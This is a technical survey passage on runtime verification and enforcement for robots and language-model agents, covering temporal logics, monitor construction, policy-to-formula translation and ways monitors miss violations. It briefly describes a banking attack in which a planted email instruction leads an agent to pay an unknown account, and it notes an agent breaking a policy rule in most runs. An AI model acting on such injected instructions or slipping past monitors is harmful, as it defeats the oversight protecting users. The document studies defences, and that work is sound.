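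Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces, whereas an agent's session usually ends. In LTLf, the variant for finite traces, F deliver is false if the run ends without a delivery. P2 then has a definite answer, but someone has to decide what counts as the end. If staff switch the robot off overnight with a box on board, that could count as the end of the run, which would violate P2, or as a pause.

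### Time limits

P3 limits the number of events between pickup and delivery. LTL can express this by repeating X. With a limit of five, a pickup at one step requires X deliver, or XX deliver, and so on up to XXXXX deliver. A limit in minutes needs metric temporal logic, which attaches an interval to each operator:

G(pickup → F[0,600] deliver)

requires a delivery within 600 seconds of each pickup. The untimed operators are the special case where the interval is [0, ∞), as *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) defines them.

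Each step now needs a timestamp as well as a position, because position doesn't measure how much time passes between steps. In an example from *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022), an event that collects data has timestamp 0 and the next event, which accesses data, has timestamp 361.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* illustrates why timestamps matter with a rule that an agent may export data only if someone consented within the past 24 hours. An export 12 hours after consent satisfies the rule and one 48 hours after violates it, although the actions are identical. The later export is allowed if consent is renewed 10 hours before it. The researchers wrote these logs themselves because the benchmarks they studied record no timestamps, so the example shows what the logic can express but not how often such rules would catch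 a real failure.

### Doors, payees and files

Plain LTL needs a separate copy of P1 for every door. That is tedious in a hospital and impossible for a payment agent, whose next payee may be anyone with a bank account. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). One formula then covers every robot r and door d:

G ∀r ∀d (enter(r,d) → O grant(r,d)).

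*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes two banking runs that only such a formula can tell apart. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the lookup returns the payee's account number. In the other, an attacker has planted a payment instruction in an email, and the account number appears nowhere but in the email's text. The rule

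G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

allows the first transfer and flags the second, where known_payee(p) means that p has appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. Engineers could also program this check by hand in a rule engine that remembers earlier events, but the formula states the policy explicitly and an existing monitor can evaluate it.

MFOTL can also express counts and averages. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) gives a rule that no user may have more than five withdrawal peaks in 31 days, where a peak is a withdrawal of at least twice the user's average over that period.

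Monitoring tools accept only some formulas. A monitor can list the doors that the robot is now entering without an earlier grant, because the events name them, but it cannot list everything that the robot is not entering, because that set may be infinite. Formulas must therefore take their candidate values from recorded events. The log must also include the identifiers, and the monitor may have to store every payee that has appeared in it.

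### Signals with a degree of satisfaction

A rule about the robot's speed and its distance from people is easier to state in numbers than in events. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds its atomic propositions from comparisons of real-valued signals. Let d be the distance to the nearest person in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The rule that the robot must slow down near people could be

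G(d ≥ 2 ∨ v ≤ 0.5).

Besides true or false, STL can return a number called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The robustness of a comparison is its margin, here d − 2 and 0.5 − v. "Or" takes the larger value, "and" takes the smaller, "not" changes the sign, G takes the smallest value over time, and F takes the largest. Suppose the robot passes someone at 1.5 metres while moving at 0.3. The margins are −0.5 and 0.2, so the robustness at that moment is 0.2. Later it passes someone at 1.8 metres while moving at 0.9. The margins are −0.2 and −0.4, so the robustness at that moment is −0.2. If that is the lowest value in the run, the robustness of the whole run is −0.2 and the run violates the rule.

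A score like this distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one, which a yes-or-no verdict does not. However, 0.2 in this example is a speed and −0.2 is a distance, so unless the author rescales the signals, a larger score does not necessarily mean a safer moment. The score also depends on sampling, because a burst of speed between two samples does not appear in the trace.

### Automata, trace expressions and RML

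Some engineers prefer to draw a property as a finite automaton rather than write it as a formula. The automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive. For the rule that each entry through door 9 needs its own grant, three states are enough: closed, open and violated. A grant moves the automaton from closed to open, and an entry moves it back to closed. An entry while it is closed moves it permanently to violated. The drawing is easy to review, but combining several properties multiplies the number of states.

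Automata can also express some properties that LTL cannot, such as "the robot passes through door 7 an even number of times", which takes two states. But no finite automaton can check that a robot has returned as many trolleys as it borrowed if there is no limit on how many it may borrow. For example, if the robot can borrow from zero to ten trolleys, an automaton with ten states must end in the same state for at least two of these eleven cases. It then can't distinguish them, although they require different numbers of returns. LTL has the same limitation because every LTL formula translates into a finite automaton.

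Trace expressions remove this limitation. They build sets of traces from smaller sets by sequence, union, intersection and shuffle (interleaving), and an expression may refer to itself. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, give the matching of push and pop operations on a stack as a protocol that finite automata cannot represent but trace expressions can. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) turns trace expressions into a practical notation. Its specifications have two parts: event types, which are patterns that pick out events in the log, and a term that arranges these types into allowed sequences. The trolley rule, adapted from a pattern in RML's *Verification of stacks and LIFO properties*, takes one line once the event types exist:

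`Main = { let x; borrow(x) (Main | return(x)) }?;`

The variable x holds the identity of the borrowed trolley. After the loan, the return of that trolley may interleave (written |) with further loans and returns, each with its own x. The question mark allows a trace with no loans. A completed trace satisfies the property only if every borrowed trolley has been returned.

Variables can carry other data too. *RV4JaCa* (2022) uses them to enforce the order of messages between the right senders and receivers in a system that allocates hospital beds. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) specifies that an agent that has moved north some distance must next move south the same distance.

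RML's operators can mislead readers who know them from textbooks. Ancona, Mascardi and Ferrando (2020), in *Can determinism and compositionality coexist in RML?*, explain that an RML monitor always tries the left-hand part of an expression first and never goes back. Suppose a specification allows an optional request, followed by an optional request-grant pair. The trace "request, grant" should pass, with the first part skipped. However, the monitor matches the request to the first part, so it can then accept only another request and rejects the grant. This rule keeps monitors fast, and RML can check first-in-first-out queues in time proportional to the length of the trace, but people who write RML specifications have to test them.

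The extra power is often unnecessary. If the robot can have at most four trolleys out at once, an automaton with five counting states and a violation state can check the numbers.

### Rules and contracts for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language-model agents use simpler notations. A typical rule checks the agent's next call and blocks, for example, payments above a certain amount. Xiao and colleagues compare several systems with more elaborate rules. Each AgentSpec rule combines a triggering event, conditions on the current context and an action to take. FORGE uses the query language Datalog without temporal operators, so its rules can require that an event happened earlier but not that one happens later. Invariant Guardrails matches patterns such as one call followed by another, but it has no formal semantics, so its behavior in unusual cases depends on the implementation.

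Xiao and colleagues write contracts in LTLf. Each contract consists of an assumption, which states what the environment must provide, and a guarantee, which states what the agent must do. For the robot, the assumption could be that the door controller answers every request, and the guarantee could be P3. If the controller is down, a late delivery does not count as a violation by the robot.

The propositions in these contracts come from a fixed vocabulary of tests, such as whether the agent calls a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, and how often the agent has made a call. In one contract, a refund needs earlier approval and may not exceed $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50 after approval, the contract fails before the refund takes place. The software also tests whether all the contracts in a library can be satisfied at once and, if not, finds the smallest conflicting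 sets. A hospital, for example, would want to know whether a delivery deadline conflicts with a ban on using the lifts before installing both.

Agents built on symbolic logic can contain their own checks. Costantini proposes an interval temporal logic in which one expression contains the events that trigger a check, the property that should then hold, and an optional repair. The agent pauses to check itself against these expressions when needed or at a set frequency.

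| Property | Suitable language | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above a set amount | Rule on a single call | The pending call's arguments |
| No entry through door 9 before a grant | Past-time LTL | Events in the right order |
| A delivery follows every pickup | LTL, or LTLf if runs end | For LTLf, a definition of the end |
| Delivery within ten minutes | Metric temporal logic | Reliable timestamps |
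| No entry through any door without a grant for it | MFOTL | Identifiers in every event |
| Slow movement near people, with a margin | STL | Sampled, comparable signals |
| An even number of passages through door 7 | Finite automaton | A fixed number of states |
| As many returns as loans, without a limit | RML | Item identifiers and growing memory |
| Refunds only after approval, if the policy service works | Contract in LTLf | Events from the agent and its environment |

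### Mistakes that produce a valid but wrong formula

A grammatical formula can still express the wrong property. If someone writes enter(door_9) where the log has enter(door9), the condition in "if the robot enters, a grant came earlier" is never true. The formula then holds on every trace, including the one in which the robot broke P1. Logicians say the formula holds vacuously. A robot that never goes through a door also satisfies P1 vacuously, but in that case the result is correct. A monitor's report is therefore more informative if it includes how often the condition was true.

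The reverse problem is a rule that requires an event the log can never contain. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied the rule "no destructive action without earlier approval" to 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot respond to proposed actions, so no run contained an approval and the rule prohibited all destructive actions.

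Leaving out an identifier makes a rule too lenient. The formula G(enter → O grant) accepts the robot's trace because the grant for door 7 at event 3 also counts for door 9 at event 5. The log is complete, but the formula doesn't use the door numbers in it. In RML, the scope of a variable also matters. The RML guide warns that a variable declared for the whole specification keeps the first value it receives. A rule for opening and closing files written this way works for only one file, and the equivalent rule for doors would work for only the first door.

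Reversing an implication can make a rule accept a forbidden passage and flag a permitted one. Instead of "every entry has an earlier grant", an author might write G(O grant9 → enter9). The trace satisfies this formula because the controller never granted access to door 9. The same formula for door 7 fails at event 3, because the robot has a grant but is not yet going through the door.

A time limit meant in minutes goes wrong when the author writes it as a number of steps. A robot stuck behind a stretcher for three hours may log no events, so a limit of five events would not expire. In Xiao and colleagues' contracts, the operator X refers to the agent's next action, however long that takes, and tool-call results do not count as steps.

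Published work also contains slips of notation. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of language-model agents, explains "φ since ψ" as ψ having held since φ was true, the reverse of the usual order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* prints its payee rule as "always, for all p, a transfer to p and no earlier record of p". This describes a violation but states it as a requirement. Taken literally, it would require the agent to pay every payee at every step, with no earlier record of any of them.

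Two short traces would expose most of these mistakes in P1. A correct formula must reject the robot's seven-event trace and accept the same trace without event 5. A formula with the misspelt name or the missing identifier wrongly accepts the first trace. The formula with the reversed implication wrongly rejects the second, as does the version with U that requires a grant for door 9. To classify a third trace, with two entries on one grant, the author would have to decide what a grant covers.

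### How well language models translate policies into formulas

Costantini quotes earlier researchers who called specification the biggest bottleneck to deploying runtime verification, and Dantas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language-model agents. A language model could ease this by turning written policies into formulas. Published accuracy figures range from under 10% to nearly 100%, largely because they measure different tasks.

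Translators score highest on the logical structure of a sentence. *GinSign* (2025) tested them in three simulated settings (traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse). Two trained systems got the operators and their arrangement right in 95–100% of cases, while a system that only prompted GPT-4.1 did so in about 42%. One of the trained systems, Lang2LTL, also tried to match each proposition to the right name in the setting. When the test also required these matches to be correct, its accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for the warehouse. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found the same pattern with its own benchmark. A translator that made this kind of error on P1 would get "no entry before a grant" right but attach it to the wrong door or the wrong kind of event.

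*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translation in context and reports much lower figures. Its own system's formulas were grammatical 93.7% of the time but had the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. The system also screens for formulas that every trace or no trace satisfies, and 86.2% of its output passed all these checks. Most of its wrong formulas therefore passed the automatic checks. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 7.1% and 15.4%, but these models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

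Models produce more correct formulas when they have outside help. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricted small models to grammatical output and gave them relevant examples, which raised Mistral-7B's share of correct formulas from 7.1% to 40.0%. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 24.8–34.2% of translations had the right meaning, though these were translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems.

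*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) is more optimistic, describing the accuracy that current models reach with only a few examples in the prompt as practically significant. The models did best when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time scope. They often reversed the implication when translating one requirement, but every model got full marks on another that the researchers had rated hard. Human impressions of difficulty may therefore be a poor guide to which formulas need review.

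The scoring methods also differ. The same property can be written as many different formulas, so *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses the program Spot to test whether the model's formula and the reference formula allow exactly the same traces. This test requires both formulas to use the same propositions. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) lets the model choose its own names. It counts exact matches and uses another language model to judge the rest, so the judge's errors affect the score.

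Xiao and colleagues' procedure addresses the naming problem by having the language model write a formula with placeholders, which a fixed program then connects to the vocabulary of tests. The system translates the result back into English for a person to review. English and Walker's benchmark includes sample traces for testing formulas, which would catch errors that a reviewer might miss in a fluent translation.

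### A correct translation of the wrong policy

All these scores compare a formula with a reference formula or with the text of a requirement, so they do not measure whether the requirement is what people want. A robot that followed a perfect translation of P1 would stay in front of a closed door during a fire alarm and block the corridor, because whoever wrote P1 did not think of fires.

The payee rule has a similar gap because it uses "known payee" as a proxy for "legitimate payee". The first payment to a legitimate new landlord violates the rule, and a payment to a former supplier who has turned to fraud complies with it.

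Written policies can also contain rules that agents hardly ever follow. Xiao and colleagues turned the policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, into contracts. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful. The contract reflects the text accurately, but someone responsible for the service has to decide whether the agents are at fault or the rule is pointless, because the figure is consistent with both. The contracts cover only the 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They omit rules that depend on facts in the company's database, so an agent could satisfy every contract and still break the policy.

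Translating the formula back into English only confirms that the formula matches the text. Asking hospital staff which of a few example traces they would allow is more likely to reveal the problem, provided that one of the traces contains a fire alarm.

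## Turning a property into a monitor and reading its verdicts

Once the hospital has chosen a formula, a program can generate the monitor from it. But an LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, and the monitor has received only the first few events.

### Three verdicts for an unfinished run

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by giving LTL formulas a three-valued meaning on finite traces. They call the result LTL₃. Let u be the trace so far and φ the formula. The verdict on u is

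- satisfied, if φ holds on every infinite trace that begins with u;
- violated, if φ holds on no infinite trace that begins with u;
- inconclusive, if φ holds on some of these traces and fails on others.

A trace with the verdict "violated" is a bad prefix, and one with the verdict "satisfied" is a good prefix. Both verdicts are final, because further events only narrow the possible continuations. Engineers can therefore switch the monitor off once it issues either one.

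The definition also requires the monitor to report a violation at the first event after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. For example, G p, G(p ∨ X false) and G(p ∨ F false) all mean "p always holds", because "false" never holds at any step. If p fails at event 5, an LTL₃ monitor reports a violation at event 5 for all three formulas. Methods based on "informative" prefixes wait until the trace contains explicit evidence against every relevant part of the formula. They report a violation of G p at event 5 and of G(p ∨ X false) at event 6, but they never report one for G(p ∨ F false), because no finite trace can show "false" failing forever. People wouldn't write that formula on purpose, but a similar contradiction can go unnoticed in a long formula assembled from several rules.

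### Building the monitor as an automaton

An LTL₃ monitor is a finite automaton with a verdict attached to each state. Bauer and colleagues construct it in six steps:

1. Take the formula φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces. It accepts a trace if it can read it in such a way that it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton may be nondeterministic, which means that one event can lead to several states.
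3. For each state, compute whether the automaton could accept any infinite trace from there.
4. Turn each Büchi automaton into an ordinary automaton for finite traces, which accepts if it can be in a state that passed step 3. The automaton for φ now accepts the finite traces that can still go on to satisfy φ. The automaton for ¬φ accepts those that can still go on to violate it.
5. Make both automata deterministic by treating each set of states that an automaton could be in as a single state.
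6. Run the two side by side as one machine and merge states that behave identically. The verdict is "violated" if the automaton for φ rejects, "satisfied" if the automaton for ¬φ rejects, and "inconclusive" if both accept.

P1 for door 7, in the version where one grant covers all later entries, is (¬enter7 U grant7) ∨ G ¬enter7. The automaton for this formula starts in a waiting state and stays there on any event except an entry. A grant takes it to a second state, which it never leaves. The automaton for the negation also starts in a waiting state, but stays there on any event except a grant. An entry takes it to a state that records the violation. All four states pass step 3.

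Events 0 to 2 leave both automata waiting, so the verdict is inconclusive. Event 3 is the grant. The automaton for the negation has no move for it and rejects, which means no continuation can violate the property. The verdict therefore becomes "satisfied" before the robot has gone through the door. No grant arrives for door 9, and event 5 is an entry through it. The automaton for the formula has no move for that event, so the verdict becomes "violated". After merging, each door's monitor has three states, one per verdict.

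The early "satisfied" verdict depends on what a grant covers. If every entry needs its own grant, the robot could always go through door 7 again without one, so the monitor remains inconclusive unless the robot does so.

For P2, G(pickup → F deliver), the construction produces a monitor with only one state. Every finite trace can be extended to satisfy or violate P2, so both automata always accept and the verdict is always inconclusive.

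The monitor for P3 counts down from each pickup. With a limit of four events, it needs six states: one for no outstanding box, one for each number of events left from four to one, and one for a violation. The table shows all the verdicts on the robot's trace. A "?" means the verdict is inconclusive, and the number in brackets is how many events are left before the deadline.

| Event | P1, door 7 | P1, door 9 | P2 | P3, limit 4 | P3, limit 6 |
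|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 goal(ward3) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 1 pickup(box) | ? | ? | ? | ? (4) | ? (6) |
| 2 request(door7) | ? | ? | ? | ? (3) | ? (5) |
| 3 grant(door7) | satisfied | ? | ? | ? (2) | ? (4) |
| 4 enter(door7) | satisfied | ? | ? | ? (1) | ? (3) |
| 5 enter(door9) | satisfied | violated | ? | violated | ? (2) |
| 6 deliver(box) | satisfied | violated | ? | violated | ? |

With a limit of four, the delivery at event 6 comes too late to change the verdict. With a limit of six, the delivery arrives in time to avoid a violation, but the verdict is still inconclusive rather than "satisfied" because the next pickup will start a new countdown.

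Step 2 can make an automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 5 can add a second exponential increase, so a formula of length n may need a monitor with on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Kupferman and Vardi proved that some formulas need a deterministic monitor of roughly this size. Bauer and colleagues tested 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of real specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single, permanently inconclusive state, like the one for P2. For the other 54, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. Most of the formulas are short, so these results don't show that a long contract for a software agent would also produce a small monitor. If step 5 produces too many states, the monitor can skip it and compute each set of possible states only when an event requires it.

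A deadline measured in minutes can pass without any event to trigger the monitor. Suppose the robot picks up a box and then logs nothing for two hours. It breaks the rule G(pickup → F[0,600] deliver) after ten minutes, but a monitor that runs only when an event arrives will report the violation 110 minutes late. The monitor therefore also needs a timer or regular clock events. Bauer and colleagues extend their construction to a timed version of LTL, but it becomes more complicated, partly because some of that logic's clocks measure the time until an event that has not happened yet.

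### Properties that never get a verdict

A monitor for P2 uses computing time but can never report a final verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an ugly prefix if no finite continuation of it leads to a final verdict, and every finite trace is an ugly prefix for P2. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so P2 is not monitorable. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, the property that a drone arrives at its destination and leaves it infinitely often.

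Every safety property is monitorable. If a trace is not yet a bad prefix for such a property, either some continuation of it is a bad prefix or the property can no longer be violated. Co-safety properties, whose satisfaction can always be confirmed after finitely many events, are also monitorable. For example, "the robot reaches ward 3 at some point" is a co-safety property, and its monitor reports "satisfied" when the robot arrives.

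Some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give the example F p ∨ G r, which could mean "the robot returns to its charger at some point, or its battery stays above 20% forever". A return to the charger would satisfy the property, and the monitor can never rule one out. If the robot never returns, the monitor never reaches a verdict, whether the battery stays above 20% and the property holds, or the battery runs flat and the property fails.

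Monitorability is therefore a weak guarantee. The combined requirement "P1 and P2", with a separate grant for every entry, is monitorable because the robot could always violate it by going through a door without a grant. Yet its monitor will never report a forgotten box. Engineers can catch this problem by checking whether each requirement is monitorable, not just the whole specification. Software can do the check, although Bollig notes that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) uses a narrower definition, under which the monitorable properties are exactly the safety properties.

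The verdicts so far account for every continuation, including ones the real robot could never produce. Bollig also defines monitors that check only the continuations permitted by a model of the system. Suppose each robot carries one box per shift and the shift ends when it docks. After the delivery at event 6, no further pickup is possible, so P2 becomes "satisfied". If the robot docks with the box on board, P2 becomes "violated". A model can thus make a liveness property monitorable, but the verdict is only as reliable as the model. For example, if a nurse gives the robot a second box, "satisfied" may be wrong.

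### Updating the answer from the previous event

A property about the past allows a simpler monitor. Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, developed the method at NASA for testing software. It relies on the fact that the value of a past-time operator depends only on the current event and on values from one step earlier:

- O φ holds now if φ holds now, or if O φ held at the previous step.
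- φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held at the previous step.

The generator takes a formula and writes a small program to monitor it. For each part of the formula, the program stores one bit for the current value and one for the previous value. When an event arrives, it computes the smallest parts first and the whole formula last. If the formula is false, the program reports a violation. It then copies the current values over the previous ones.

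For P1, the program computes enter → O grant at each step, where O grant means "granted so far". On the robot's trace, the values for the two doors are:

| Event | Door 7 granted so far | Entry to door 7 | Check for door 7 | Door 9 granted so far | Entry to door 9 | Check for door 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 goal(ward3) | no | no | holds | no | no | holds |
| 1 pickup(box) | no | no | holds | no | no | holds |
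| 2 request(door7) | no | no | holds | no | no | holds |
| 3 grant(door7) | yes | no | holds | no | no | holds |
| 4 enter(door7) | yes | yes | holds | no | no | holds |
| 5 enter(door9) | yes | no | holds | no | yes | fails |
| 6 deliver(box) | yes | no | holds | no | no | holds |

The check for door 9 fails at event 5 and holds again at event 6, because the delivery breaks no rule. P1 requires the check to hold at every step, so a monitor for the whole run needs one more bit to record the failure. The program also never reports that a property is permanently satisfied. It continues to check every entry, whereas the automaton for door 7 can stop at event 3.

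The memory a monitor needs does not grow with the length of the trace. A formula with n parts needs 2n bits, and the running time is proportional to the number of events multiplied by the size of the formula. The check for one door has four parts (the whole implication, enter, O grant and grant), so it needs eight bits.

Many rules that seem to be about the future can also be written in past-time form. For example, P3 with a limit of four can be written as "at no step did a pickup occur exactly four events ago with no delivery since". Roşu proves that every safety property can take the form "at every step, the history so far is acceptable". However, past-time LTL may be unable to express the condition on the history, as with the unlimited trolley loans, and there are even conditions that no program can check. For example, a safety property could allow the robot to stop after n steps only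 if n belongs to a set whose membership no algorithm can decide.

Starting the monitor late can cause false alarms. If an engineer attaches it between events 3 and 4, it misses the earlier grant, so its "granted so far" bit is still zero and it reports a violation when the robot goes through door 7. Havelund and Roşu treat the unknown past as if the system had always been in the first state the monitor observes. This is reasonable for a lasting condition, such as a gate that is down, but it doesn't recover a grant that was issued before the monitor started. The engineer would have to load the door controller's current grants into the monitor first.

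### Rules about data need growing memory

The rule for all robots and doors, G ∀r ∀d (enter(r,d) → O grant(r,d)), uses the same update but replaces the single bit with a table of pairs. When the controller grants door d to robot r, the monitor adds the pair (r,d). When r enters d, the monitor looks up the pair. A hospital with 20 robots and 300 doors needs at most 6,000 rows. The table for a payment agent has no such limit, because every new payee adds a row. The monitor can't delete old rows either, since the agent might pay the same person again years later.

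A time limit reduces the problem. If consent counts for only 24 hours, the monitor can delete older records, so its memory depends on how many people consent in a day. Single-use grants also help, because the monitor can remove the pair once an entry uses up the grant.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* used three existing tools for rules of this kind. MonPoly evaluates MFOTL formulas, including time limits, on a stream of timestamped events. Users write each rule as a description of a violation, such as "r enters d and nobody granted d to r earlier", and MonPoly searches the stream for matches. VeriMon handles the same kind of formula, and its core has a machine-checked correctness proof. DejaVu handles first-order past-time formulas but needs an extension for time limits. It stores sets of values as binary decision diagrams, graphs that can represent a large set compactly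 by sharing common parts.

In recorded run 395 from that study, an agent searches a database, reads a record, asks for confirmation and deletes the record. The conversion software drops the search and the read, which leaves approval(395) followed by destructive(395), and MonPoly reports no violation. Run 0 contains export(0) and no approval, so MonPoly reports a violation. The number in brackets identifies only the run, and a rule that distinguished individual records would need more memory.

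### What the verdict means when the run ends

An inconclusive verdict is useful while the robot is working, but less useful in a report on a finished shift. A past-time formula still gives a definite answer, which is its value at the last event. For a formula about the future, someone has to decide how to treat the steps after the trace ends.

Suppose the shift ends at event 4, with the box on board and a limit of six events. The formula for P3 requires a delivery at one of the next six steps after the pickup, but only three of those steps exist. A "strong" reading of X makes "next" false if there is no next step, so the robot has broken P3. A "weak" reading makes it true, so the robot has not. In the plain-language version of P3, a box on board breaks the property when the count runs out. The count has not run out here, so the weak reading matches that version. A hospital that wants no boxes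 on board overnight needs the strong reading or an extra rule.

Bauer and colleagues point to their earlier four-valued semantics, which uses both readings to distinguish between inconclusive traces. For P2, it separates a run that would be acceptable if it stopped now from one that would not. From event 1 to event 5 the robot has an undelivered box, so P2 would fail if the run stopped. After event 6 it would hold. This gives staff a provisional answer for a property that LTL₃ can never decide, though it can change with every pickup and delivery. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds other intermediate verdicts, such as "unknown, but it will never be violated", for monitors that receive only part of the information.

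### Monitoring split among several agents

The monitors described so far receive every event in one place. In a hospital with many robots, each robot records its own entries and the door controller records the grants. The simplest arrangement is to send all these events to a central monitor, but checking then stops whenever that machine or the network fails.

The alternative is to give each agent a local monitor. The property determines how much information the monitors must exchange. For P1, a grant to one robot doesn't affect another, so if the controller sends each robot its own grants, each robot's monitor can check P1 without contacting the others.

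The property "two robots are never in the lift at the same time" cannot be split this way. Bollig defines a verdict for an observer with a partial view, which is final only if every possible run matching the observations gives the same answer. When robot A is in the lift, its monitor receives no information about robot B, so its verdict must remain inconclusive. If B is also in the lift, B's monitor is inconclusive for the same reason. Exchanging these verdicts would not reveal the violation that the two logs together show, so the monitors have to exchange the events themselves.

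A final verdict is easier to share. If one monitor has ruled out every acceptable run, information from other agents cannot make any of those runs possible again, so a single message can settle the question for the whole group. This holds only if monitors never issue a final verdict early, so *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) allows "satisfied" and "violated" only when the verdict can no longer change.

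Events from different agents must also be in the right order. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* assumes that all agents share a clock and adapts the three-valued automaton accordingly. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends the three-valued approach to the temporal logic LTrL to handle runs in which some events have no fixed order. Lost or uncertain events cause further problems, which are especially common with learned components.

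### Testing the monitor

A monitor that misses violations makes an agent look better behaved than it is. One way to find such faults is to write a second program that checks the same property by a different method, then compare the two programs' verdicts.

Ferrando did this with Reelay, the temporal monitor for his incident-response agent. The property allows the agent to repair a system only if an approval came at most six steps earlier and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system) at most three steps earlier. It also forbids reports that contain secrets. The test uses six kinds of step: an approval, a checkpoint, a neutral step, an attempted repair, an attempt to send a public report and an attempt to send a secret one. Reelay and a separate Python evaluator processed all 1,554 possible sequences of one to four such steps and gave a verdict after every step. All 5,910 pairs of verdicts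 matched.

This result supports Reelay's basic logic but not its handling of the limits. Nothing in a four-step sequence is more than three steps old, so a monitor that ignored both limits would also have passed. Ferrando therefore added 35 longer cases, with approvals one to eight steps old and checkpoints one to five steps old. Reelay allowed the repair exactly when both were recent enough. He notes that the enumeration is not a proof for traces of unlimited length.

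For small automata, exhaustive testing can amount to a proof. If two deterministic automata with a and b states give different verdicts on any trace, they also differ on one shorter than a + b events. The monitor for door 9 has three states. If an engineer knows that an implementation of it has at most five, testing every trace of up to seven events is enough. With three kinds of event (grant, entry and anything else), that makes 3,279 traces. The number soon becomes impractical. Ferrando's six kinds of step give over 72 million sequences of up to ten steps. For larger monitors, a general proof like VeriMon's is the stronger option.

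Comparing the verdicts of several tools can also reveal faults. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which harmless-looking steps together cause harm. Separately developed programs are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same runs. DejaVu was developed independently, but VeriMon is the verified core of MonPoly, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence of correctness.

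However, all three tools received the same events, so their agreement cannot reveal errors in those events. The study's conversion software identified approvals by searching for keywords. In another benchmark, the keyword "ack" matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and the software classified some calls that only read data as approvals. Even a perfect monitor would have accepted these false approvals. The researchers found the errors when they checked the conversion.

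A test of the whole system therefore has to start from raw logs and compare the result with a separate record. In his enforcement experiments, Ferrando decided in advance which requests were unsafe and checked a ledger of the actions that took place, so he didn't judge the monitors by their own verdicts. An equivalent test for the delivery robot would be to send it through a door without a grant and compare the monitor's report with footage from a camera there.

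## Blocking or correcting an action when the monitor objects

The monitor for door 9 reports a violation at event 5, when the robot is already through the door. To prevent the entry, the software has to query the monitor before the robot enters and keep the door shut until it receives a verdict. This is runtime enforcement, which uses verdicts to block, replace or delay an action before it takes effect.

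### Holding an action until the verdict arrives

A hook that only observes cannot stop an action. A sensor on door 9, for example, can report each time the robot passes, but stopping the robot requires a lock that the software controls. The same limit applies even when the hook runs before the action. AgenticRV, Ferrando's enforcement system, can record a tool request before it goes out but cannot stop it if engineers configured that connection only to observe.

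When AgenticRV holds an operation, it queries the monitors responsible for it. These monitors may use different formal languages and sets of verdicts, so AgenticRV translates each verdict into a common value such as "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error". A policy then combines the values. In Ferrando's experiments, one rejection from a mandatory monitor is enough to block the operation.

An LTL₃ monitor for P1 with single-use grants returns "inconclusive" at every harmless step, so the software has to treat that verdict as permission or the robot would never move. The gate that Xiao and colleagues built for their contracts does this, blocking only when a violation has become permanent. But if a monitor is inconclusive because it lacks data, caution may be better. Engineers also have to choose whether the system lets the operation proceed (fail-open) or blocks it (fail-closed) when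 no usable verdict arrives.

### What each response can guarantee

Blocking is the simplest response, but there are others:

| Response | Example with the robot | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The lock on door 9 stays shut | The entry does not happen, but the delivery may not happen either |
| Replace | The software sends the robot to door 7 instead | Only what a check of the new action establishes |
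| Ask a person | A nurse decides whether to open the door | No entry without consent, though the consent may be careless |
| Hand over to a backup controller | A simple program brings the robot to a halt | Safety, if the handover comes early enough |
| Compensate afterwards | Staff disinfect the room behind door 9 | Less damage, but the entry has happened |

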